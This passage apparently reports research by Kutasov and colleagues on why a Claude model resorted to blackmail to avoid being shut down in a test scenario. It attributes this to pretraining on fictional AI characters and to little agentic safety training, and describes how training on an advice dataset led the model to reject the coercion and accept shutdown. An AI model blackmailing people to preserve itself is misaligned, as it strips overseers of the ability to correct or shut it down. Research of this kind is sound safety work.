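Kutasov and colleagues think this behaviour arose mainly because the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI characters behave in stories. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with hardly any cases where the model could use tools and act for itself. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude, so part of its good behaviour may have been tied to the name. After training on the advice dataset, the model considered the same blackmail, rejected it as coercion, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company.
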